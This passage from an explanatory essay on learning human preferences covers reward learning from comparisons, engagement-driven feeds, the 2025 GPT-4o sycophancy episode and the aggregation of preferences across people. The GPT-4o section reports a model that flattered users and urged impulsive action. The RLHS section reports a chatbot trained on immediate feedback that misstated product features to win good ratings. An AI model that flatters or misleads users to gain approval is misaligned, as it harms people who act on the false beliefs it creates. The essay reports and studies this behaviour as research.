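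The second axiom also requires that an episode have only a passing effect on the long-run future. In the person's picture, the share of time that the world eventually spends in each situation must not depend on how the episode ended. The theorem needs this condition because it adds up rewards forever without discounting them. If one episode left her better off than another by 1 at every later step, its total advantage would be infinite, and no finite V(z) could represent it. An evening of scrolling probably meets the condition, but leaving school or suffering a permanent injury does not, and the future matters most in choices like these. In such cases, the theorem neither guarantees that learning will succeed nor shows that it must fail.

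The reward function must also assign rewards to single steps, based on situations that the computer can observe. Suppose a runner values finishing a marathon more if she has trained for it. The reward function can capture this only if the description of the finish includes whether she trained. Marklund and Van Roy call the reliance on observed situations a strong assumption and expect that it could be relaxed.

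Finally, the theorem concerns the student's preferences between *all* possible episodes. Suppose she compares only episodes that end at bedtime, the night before her exam. Everything she feels about her marks then goes into V. If the designer discards V, the remaining rewards are 6 for scrolling and 2 for study, and the assistant will recommend scrolling because it has no reward for good marks. To learn that she cares about her marks, the computer needs some episodes that include the results.

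Those episodes would also help distinguish the present-biased student from the one who doubts that the exam will go ahead and the one who doesn't care much about marks. In episodes that end at bedtime, all three count later effects at 0.4 of their worth, so they give scrolling a future value of −2 and study one of 1.6. If they also compare good and bad results on the day the results come out, the student who doesn't care much about marks will put them 3.6 apart, and the other two will put them 9 apart. An assistant that knows the exam is on will then recommend scrolling to the student who doesn't care much and study to the other two. For the present-biased student, this recommendation favours her breakfast plan, because the theorem's endless futures give every step equal weight.

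Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on simulated people. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. Both simulated people compared short random episodes and, as in the model, usually chose the one with the higher bootstrapped return. The method recovered the same rewards from both. When the two episodes in a pair never ended in the same square, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning became much slower when the researchers made the future values larger, and faster again when they made all the episodes end in the same square.

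The computer can be wrong about the situation too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't observe the situation directly and has to estimate it using an imperfect model of the world. Errors in those estimates distort the rewards it learns, adding to the usual error from having too few answers.

Bootstrapped return has one clear advantage over the other rules, because if people judge only the episode itself, the computer can set every future value to zero and still recover the right rewards. Assuming partial return when people count the future is a more serious error. Suppose one action is worth 0 and leads to a situation worth 1, while another is worth 0.5 and leads to a situation worth −1. Someone who counts the future prefers the first episode, by 1 to −0.5. If this pair comes up often enough, a computer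 that assumes partial return will give the first action the larger reward. This can happen even when the person's beliefs are correct. But if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three rules will reliably recover what they want.

### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs a van $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Each coin earns $1 and each roadblock costs $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. People played the game, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move episodes. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a test of how the game works and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

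The researchers then measured how well each rule predicted the answers, using a loss that is lower when the rule gives a higher probability to what people chose. Giving each option a probability of 50 per cent results in a loss of 0.693. Partial return had a loss of 0.620 and regret 0.573, roughly equivalent to giving people's answers probabilities of 54 and 56 per cent. Regret did better, but neither rule predicted individual answers well, partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree.

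Moves in this game always have the same result, so we can write each rule as a weighted sum of the value of the first situation, the rewards in the episode and the value of the last situation. In a second, more informative analysis, Knox and colleagues estimated these weights from the data. The weights are shown here with the largest set to 1.

| | First situation | Rewards in the episode | Last situation |
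|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People's answers | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

People gave the future almost as much weight as the episode itself, so partial return poorly describes what they compared. The weight on the first situation was about halfway between the values that bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage imply, which suggests that people made some allowance for a bad start. Knox and colleagues also tried a version of bootstrapped return that uses the best possible future, and found that rewards learned with regret led to behaviour that was at least as good. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that adding a term for the first situation would make their own rule more general.

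Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return differ most when people's beliefs are false. The study can't show what people do in that case, because the researchers taught everyone how the game works and excluded those who hadn't understood it. They also told people that the aim was to make as much money as possible, which encourages thinking beyond three moves, whereas someone watching a robot dance might reasonably care only about the dance.

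Knox and colleagues also argue that people's choices between episodes are more informative if they reflect regret rather than partial return. Suppose a robot can take 0 for certain or gamble on a coin toss, losing 10 on tails. The gamble is worth taking if heads wins 11, but not if it wins 9. A person who consistently ranks episodes by partial return will put winning above the safe option and losing below it in both cases, so we can't tell from her answers whether the robot should gamble. If she ranks them by regret, we can, because she judges the decision rather than its result. Marklund and Van Roy reply that longer episodes can also provide this information. An episode with one win and one loss totals 1 if the prize is 11 and −1 if it is 9, so her ranking of it against two safe choices shows whether the robot should gamble.

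Partial return also has a practical weakness when both episodes in a pair have the same number of steps, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step then changes none of the predicted answers. That amount could turn a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, which would make a delivery van avoid its destination for ever. In the first round of Knox and colleagues' data, rewards learned with partial return led to worse results than moving at random. The researchers then collected extra pairs to help partial return, including some in which one episode ended earlier than the other. With all the data, partial return and regret both produced nearly perfect deliveries, but regret succeeded more often when the computer had fewer than about a hundred answers. Bootstrapped return would have the same weakness as partial return if every episode were equally long.

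Regret assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful in a difficult task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between partial return and regret, under which people need only understand how things will go if the agent carries on as it is, not how they would go if it acted perfectly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem in its simulated feedback by comparing whole trajectories instead of short pieces, which leaves out no future if nothing follows the episode. But a preference between long trajectories gives little information about which step made one better.

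### Leading people to one rule

Designers can try to get people to follow the rule that the computer uses to interpret their choices, instead of looking for the rule people already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried several ways to do this, mostly in the same delivery game. All participants learned the same rewards, so any difference in their answers came from how they used those rewards to compare episodes.

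| What the researchers did | People in each group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each episode's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

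The last experiment bears most directly on what "prefer" means. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", which leaves open what to compare. A second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their answers shifted a little towards partial return. A third group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their answers shifted towards regret by an amount that could easily be chance. The control group's answers were already closer to regret, which left less room for a shift in that direction.

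Teaching people to calculate regret worked in the game where they learned it but not in a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them, since people taught regret reported more difficulty concentrating than people taught partial return. Those taught partial return followed it closely, but the rewards the computer learned from their answers were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to the weaknesses of partial return itself.

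In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them consider where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards regret, but not towards the rule that considers where the van ended up. So the wording matters, but designers can't yet predict how. Each group also had only ten people, and the statistical tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although one person's answers are probably similar.

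Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately ask about both outcomes and decisions. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a bad idea. For the student, this would mean asking which evening she would enjoy more and, separately, which she would choose. That seems better than asking one vague question and guessing which of the two she answered.

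People may also consider how their answer will affect the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Such an answer expresses an overall preference about the system's future behaviour rather than about the episode on the screen.

The differences between the rules matter less for most current language models, because people usually compare single replies instead of long sequences of actions, and the rules make largely the same predictions about single replies. But someone who prefers one piece of advice to another may be judging how pleasant it is to read or what will happen if she follows it, and the rules can't distinguish these if they treat the reply as the whole episode.

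### Instructions or choices

People can also tell a system what they want, though they may leave out something important. A traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, because she didn't think to rule it out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions with choices in an experiment on 267 American adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either the earlier choices or the instructions, and asked it to predict the new choices.

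It predicted 74 per cent correctly from the choices and 71 per cent from the instructions. As few as two earlier choices did as well as the instructions. Choices worked better for about half of the people, instructions for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When people had to pick which of the two an agent should use, they chose the better one about as often as if they had guessed.

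The gap seems to have arisen mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices did. The models' ability to follow instructions therefore seems to have mattered less, although Yamin, Tang and colleagues found in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that many models have significant weaknesses in adopting preferences that a user describes, at least in medical diagnosis.

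Ellis and Huang measured how well an agent predicts people's choices, not how well off it leaves them. This matters because choices had the largest advantage among people who often broke the standard rules for choosing under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so according to the standard theory she should choose the same prize both times. An agent that has learned from her choices will repeat this reversal with her money. It is right to do so if the reversal expresses how she really feels about certainty, but not if it is a mistake, and we can't tell which from prediction rates.

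The lotteries also offered little besides money, so nobody had to weigh an enjoyable activity against its consequences. The student does, and an instruction from her could reveal something that thirteen evenings of choices might not. If she tells her assistant that she wants to study *because of the exam*, it can infer that she no longer has that reason when the lecturer cancels the exam.

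## Systems trained on people's immediate reactions

Most people never give the systems they use a reason like that. They click, keep watching or press a thumbs-up button. A company records the reaction, treats it as a sign of what the person prefers, and adjusts its system to get more reactions like it.

Suppose the student's feed offers her a video called "Pass any exam without studying". She clicks before seeing any of it, so her click reflects what she expects from the title. If she watches to the end, she may be enjoying it, hoping for a useful tip, or no longer deciding whether to keep watching. If she then gives it a thumbs-up, she has seen the video but still has to guess whether its advice will work. All three reactions come before the exam, so anything the company learns from them about the video's later effects depends on her forecast of those effects.

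### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that relies on one such reaction, the length of a session. The model assumes that the platform wants only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misreading them and not from chasing advertising money. The paper compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else.

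In the model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", and she looks at one item of content after another. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average worth of an item to system 2 while she still wants content.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this *moreishness*.

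On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, and gains v − W from each. She then sees another p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to her, and loses W on each. So:

**expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform altogether. The table shows examples with v = 3 and W = 1.

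| Content | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2, p = 0 | 2 | 4 |
| q = 2/3, p = 0 | 3 | 6 |
| q = 1/2, p = 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| q = 1/2, p = 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| q = 1/2, p = 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| q = 1/2, p = 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Suppose the platform starts with the content in the first row and changes it, and her sessions grow from two items to three. If the new content holds her interest for longer, her benefit has risen from 4 to 6. If it is only more moreish, her benefit has fallen to 3. The platform can't tell from the length of her sessions which of these has happened. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her sessions get longer until she gains nothing from visiting, and then she suddenly quits.

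Moreishness can benefit her, because the things that make content hard to put down can also make it better. If each item is worth 3 + 2p instead of 3, her benefit at p = 0.5 is 5, compared with 4 from content with no moreishness. Longer sessions leave her worse off only when p exceeds 0.5.

Longer sessions can also be worse for her when system 1 plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of videos when one short one would have done. With p = 0, two items worth 3 each give a benefit of 4, while five items worth 1.5 each give 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or keeps people for longer while giving them less value per item. If little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will come close to maximising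 benefit.

The automatic part of a session shows neither an intrinsic nor an overall preference, because the user gets nothing from those items and expects nothing from them later. With present bias, the student ranks scrolling first at nine o'clock, but during automatic use she has stopped ranking anything, much like the man who browsed Reddit with a better book in the next room.

A platform could learn more by asking people after a session whether the time was well spent. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also count how many people come back, since in the model system 2 decides whether to visit. Return visits are only as good a signal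 as system 2's forecast, and the model assumes that the user knows how much she will gain on average.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking of tweets with users' own ratings. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a person was to react to them, for instance by replying or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

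The table gives the main differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement feed scored higher.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
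| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement. Judged by revealed preference, they like this feed better. The survey found that they do prefer it, but only very slightly, and that they like its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without the ranking.

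Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. So a feed that follows what people say they want might show them less from people they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

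This third feed was exploratory, and the study can't show that people would be happier with it, because the researchers built it from the same answers they would use to judge it. They also had very few tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with millions might find civil tweets from the other side that people are glad to read. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also measured their reactions to single tweets, not the effects of using the feed for months.

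The survey question was whether people wanted to see tweets like the one shown when they used Twitter. A reader who finds her opponents unpleasant but thinks she ought to know their views could honestly answer "no" if she judged the tweets only as something to read, or "yes" if she also considered their later effects.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because their replies can change what users expect to happen next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

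OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspects that the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

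OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for a related reason. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. User trials like this one measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are also reactions from people who have not yet seen the results of the advice. The trial was therefore unlikely to catch a fault that such reactions had helped to cause.

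OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In August 2025 it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

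Reporting on the April update gives a reason for caution about return visits, the signal that looked promising in the two-system model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site summarising a New York Times investigation, one candidate version of the update won its trials because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone warned against it. If a chatbot tells the student that her weak essay is brilliant, she has good reason to come back. Her deliberate side makes that decision, but based on a false belief that the chatbot gave her.

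The trouble also seems to have started before April. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same investigation, reports that the first signs were puzzling emails OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Withdrawing the April update therefore can't have fully solved the problem. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used the chatbot for long periods each day tended to fare worse, but this was a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use it more.

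### Asking after the outcome

A company could wait until people know how the advice turned out before asking them to rate it. That would be slow, and it would expose them to the consequences of bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", and in their main example, a shopping assistant, it works as follows:

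1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a list of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for instance whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. A simulated judge who knows the outcomes compares two such visits and picks the one with the better service.
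5. The researchers train the chatbot to behave as it did in the visits that the judge preferred.

Ordinary feedback skips step 3, so the judge has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its score by making that guess more optimistic. In the formula for overall worth, the simulation supplies P(f | a), the probabilities of what follows, and the judge supplies only W(f), how good or bad that would be. Marklund and Van Roy's method separates these two quantities using only people's choices.

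The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A product that met it scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one test, a small chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. When the same chatbot was trained with hindsight, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18. In a typical failure, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's list didn't specify the resolution.

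They then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, consulted one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy something. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and could return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
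| Score of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. The experiment shows the problem clearly, but its design made the solution easy. The researchers assigned each person's requirements, so there was no doubt about what that person wanted, and whether a purchase met those requirements depended on a single fact.

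The method depends on the simulation, but random errors in it do limited harm. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own model, the average purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that a flawed simulation is still safer than a customer's guess because the chatbot's words can't influence it, as long as the simulation isn't given the conversation. This is right about persuasion, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulation consistently overrates one brand, training will reward the chatbot for steering customers towards that brand, even if it describes the products honestly.

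The simulation must also show customers enough to judge the advice they received. In the main experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought. One wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. He got adjustable racks but had no way of knowing he had overpaid. Liang and his colleagues present this as a failure of their method, and a judge who saw the facts about all the products could correct it.

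A simulation that stops too early causes a similar problem. The paper proves that the error from stopping after N steps shrinks towards zero as N grows, as long as each later step counts for less than the one before. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one and rewards vary by at most 1 per step, stopping after ten steps could change a comparison by up to 3.1, but stopping after fifty could change it by less than 0.05. For a television, one step is nearly enough. For the student's evening, the simulation has to reach at least the exam results, and for advice about leaving a job or a marriage, it would have to predict years of someone's life. The researchers accept that more complex situations will need more adaptive simulations.

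### The case for immediate choices

Immediate feedback often carries real information. A viewer knows whether a joke made her laugh, and a simulation of her next week won't improve on that. On the whole, the Twitter users slightly preferred what the engagement algorithm chose for them. Later judgements also have faults. A student who rates her evening on the morning of the exam may undervalue the fun she had, as Woolley and Fishbach's results suggest. She may also blame a sensible decision for a bad result that was due to luck, unless she sees a fair sample of the ways it could have turned out.

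Their other worry is paternalism. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, a perspective they adopt without arguing for it. A company that builds this perspective into a product is deciding which of its users' conflicting choices to respect, and the company has its own interests. On the smaller matter of which model should answer a question, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says that users have no real incentive to trust OpenAI or its competitors to choose for them.

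OpenAI met this resistance when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, and that many were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. Some may have enjoyed its company, which is an intrinsic preference that a flattering chatbot can satisfy. Others may have valued it because they believed its praise or its advice, and their preference, unlike the first, depends on something that might be false. We can't tell from the protest how many users belonged to each group.

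Paternalism is a weak objection when a system only corrects a false belief. A shopping assistant that tells a customer a television lacks 8K resolution doesn't override her, since she asked for 8K and can still buy whatever she likes. The objection is stronger when a company judges that someone who knows all the facts is enjoying herself too much. Even then, the company can suggest a break instead of deciding for her. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT would start doing this during long sessions. In the two-system model, a break gives system 2 a chance to decide, so someone who was continuing automatically can leave, while anyone who still wants the content will carry on. If many people leave as soon as the reminder appears, the company also learns that their long sessions were a poor measure of what they wanted.

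## Whose preferences a system should serve

A reminder to take a break leaves the decision with the user. This makes sense if the system works only for her and getting what she wants is good for her. But people can want things that are bad for them, and many systems affect people other than the one giving instructions.

### Service and benefit

Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to a stranger. The operation, her recovery and a small lasting risk make her own life worse by 6. The stranger's recovery is worth 10 in her ranking, so overall she prefers donating by 4. She will never meet the stranger, and she has no false beliefs about the operation. Fanciullo had this kind of preference in mind, one that is rational but not good for the person who has it.

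A woman who wants to donate a kidney asks her software assistant to book the medical tests. If it owes her *service*, meaning help in getting what she ranks first, it should book them. If it owes her *benefit*, it should try to dissuade her, because her own life goes better if she keeps the kidney. The philosopher Iason Gabriel raises the same choice in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* when he asks whether an agent should do what its user intends or what is good for that user. Telling the woman more about the operation won't settle the matter, since she already knows the facts.

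An assistant designed only to benefit its user would treat a donor much as it treats a man who wants to injure himself, because both want something that leaves them worse off. Most people would say that the assistant should help the donor but should not help the man injure himself. An assistant designed only to do what its user asks makes the opposite mistake and helps them both. The two cases differ in the reason for the choice, which neither a ranking of options nor a measure of welfare includes. A sensible default is to serve the user but check with her first when she stands to lose a great deal, so that someone like the donor can briefly explain her reason.

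Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three senses of "preference" that a designer might have in mind. *Welfare preferences* concern only how a person's own life goes, so a kidney donor has a welfare preference for keeping her kidney. *All-things-considered preferences* also take in moral and social considerations, and on these she prefers to give it away. *Elicited preferences* are whatever answers a training method collects, and they may be of either kind. Suppose a company asks people whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The company has learned something about their welfare preferences, but not whether they think, all things considered, that the model should write such stories.

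### Counting a friend's wishes

When a system serves several people, a natural proposal is to add up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave this a mathematical basis in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences fit the standard theory of choice under risk, so that a utility function can represent them, and that the system's own ranking fits the theory too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system does as well. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

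U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each Uᵢ is one person's utility function, and the weights stay the same whatever the options are. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal because an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people involved. The theorem doesn't specify which of a person's preferences belong in Uᵢ, and this choice can change the result.

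Say a block of flats has a spare room, and the residents let a program decide what to do with it. Ann wants a music room, with strength 4. Bob wants a workshop, with strength 5. Cara will use neither, but she is Ann's friend and wants Ann to get her way, with strength 2. (The sum assumes that Ann's 4 and Bob's 5 are on the same scale, which is a large assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.)

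| | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, for herself | 4 | |
| Bob, for himself | | 5 |
| Total for their own lives | 4 | 5 |
| Cara, for Ann | 2 | |
| Total counting everything | 6 | 5 |

Bob gets the workshop if the program counts only what people want for themselves, but Ann gets the music room if it also counts what they want for others. This happens even though Bob wants the workshop more than Ann wants the music room, and Cara has no use for either.

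Ronald Dworkin objected to such sums in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's short reference entry *Preference*, he called people's preferences about what they themselves do or get *personal* and their preferences about what others do or get *external*. He argued that people have a right to equal consideration when someone hands out goods and opportunities, which means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones. Otherwise some people's claims count double. Ann's wish for a music room enters the sum once through her and again through Cara. With five friends like Cara, Ann would have 14 on her side, and Bob would lose because he is less popular.

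Ann and Cara each have one preference, and the program counted each once, so it did not literally count anything twice. But Dworkin's complaint is about fairness, and it still applies because how much of the building Ann gets depends on how many people like her. The complaint is more forceful when the external preference is hostile. Suppose Cara had moved out, and Ann wanted the music room with strength 6 while Bob wanted the workshop with strength 5. Ann would win on those preferences alone. If the program also counted a neighbour who disliked Ann and wanted her to lose, with strength 2, the workshop would win by 7 to 6, and Ann would lose the room because the neighbour disliked her.

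Dworkin's rule lets Cara be generous with her own share. If the building gives her a storage cupboard, she can lend it to Ann for her drums. The rule only stops her from using her goodwill to enlarge Ann's share at Bob's expense.

Excluding external preferences creates a worse problem for those who can't speak for themselves. A baby has no stated view about which medicine to buy, so its mother's preference, which is external, may be the only one that represents the baby's interests. Gabriel notes that a system aligned with human preferences will take account of future people if those alive today care about them. A designer who excludes external preferences excludes that concern too, and someone then has to find another way to include babies and future generations in the calculation.

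### Two distinctions that cross

Whether a preference concerns one's own life is separate from whether it covers an activity's consequences. External preferences are easy to confuse with overall preferences because both concern more than the immediate activity.

| | Concerns her own life | Concerns someone else |
|---|---|---|
| For what it is in itself | She would enjoy an evening of scrolling | She wants her flatmate to enjoy the evening, for the flatmate's sake |
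| For what follows from it | She wants to study because of her exam | She wants her flatmate to study, so that the flatmate gets a job and can pay the rent |

A person can care about others for their own sake, so removing external preferences removes some intrinsic ones. It also leaves many overall preferences in place, such as that of the student who ranks study first because of her exam, since her preference concerns only herself.

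The bottom right cell shows a difficulty with Dworkin's definition. The student's preference is about what her flatmate does, so it fits his definition of external. But she holds it because she would have to pay the missing rent, and a fair procedure should presumably count that loss. Sen's idea of sympathy raises a similar problem. If Cara will be miserable when Ann loses the room, her misery is part of her own life, so a procedure could ignore her vote for Ann and still count her misery. But that would bring back some of the double counting, and Ann would benefit from having friends who are easily upset.

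### Excluding some preferences

Harsanyi also wanted to exclude some preferences. In a 1977 essay, he proposed leaving out clearly antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, so it should not count hostile feelings. This rule excludes the neighbour's spite but still counts Cara's support for Ann. Harsanyi later followed Dworkin in excluding all external preferences.

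Robert Goodin defended a broader version in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued for filtering preferences before adding them up, rather than adding up all of them and then using rights to block the worst outcomes. He also thought that people could often accept this filtering by their own standards, since someone may have a spiteful preference and wish they didn't.

To apply any of these rules, the program needs to know why people want what they want. Suppose a resident called Dev votes against the music room. He might have any of three reasons:

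| Dev's reason | Does Dworkin's rule count it? | Does Harsanyi's 1977 rule count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drums will keep him awake | Yes | Yes |
| He fears that loud music will damage Ann's hearing | No | Yes |
| He wants Ann to be unhappy | No | No |

His vote is the same in every row. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism more generally. A preference ordering records that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. Anyone who launders preferences therefore needs outside standards, for example for what counts as full information or a distorted choice. The paper adds that laundering can only remove things. It can delete Dev's spite, but it can't help the residents discover that they all want somewhere to spend time together.

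Critics are right that laundering relies on outside standards, but so does giving every preference equal weight, Dev's spite included, because that is also a moral decision. The practical difficulty seems more serious, because Dev knows which reasons count and can say he is worried about his sleep even if he is acting out of spite.

### When everyone agrees for contradictory reasons

When everyone prefers the same thing, it seems safe for a system to follow that preference. Economists call this idea the *Pareto principle*, and it is the condition about shared preferences in Harsanyi's theorem.

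In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler used the example of a duel to question the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Two men have quarrelled, and each is sure he is the better shot. Suppose each man values winning at 10, losing at −20 and going home at 0. Each gives himself a 90 per cent chance of winning, so he values the duel at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and prefers to fight.

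The two men can't both be right. Let *q* be the true probability that the first man wins. The duel is then worth 30q − 20 to him and 10 − 30q to his opponent. The first man should fight only if *q* is above 2/3, and the second only if it is below 1/3, so the duel can't be a good idea for both. Whoever wins, their results add up to −10.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people have the same preference for different reasons. The Pareto principle, as economists usually state it, applies whether or not people's reasons match. Mongin thinks it is wrong to defend the principle for cases of spurious unanimity. He finds his objection especially powerful under uncertainty, where people can differ in both their forecasts and their values and still have the same preference.

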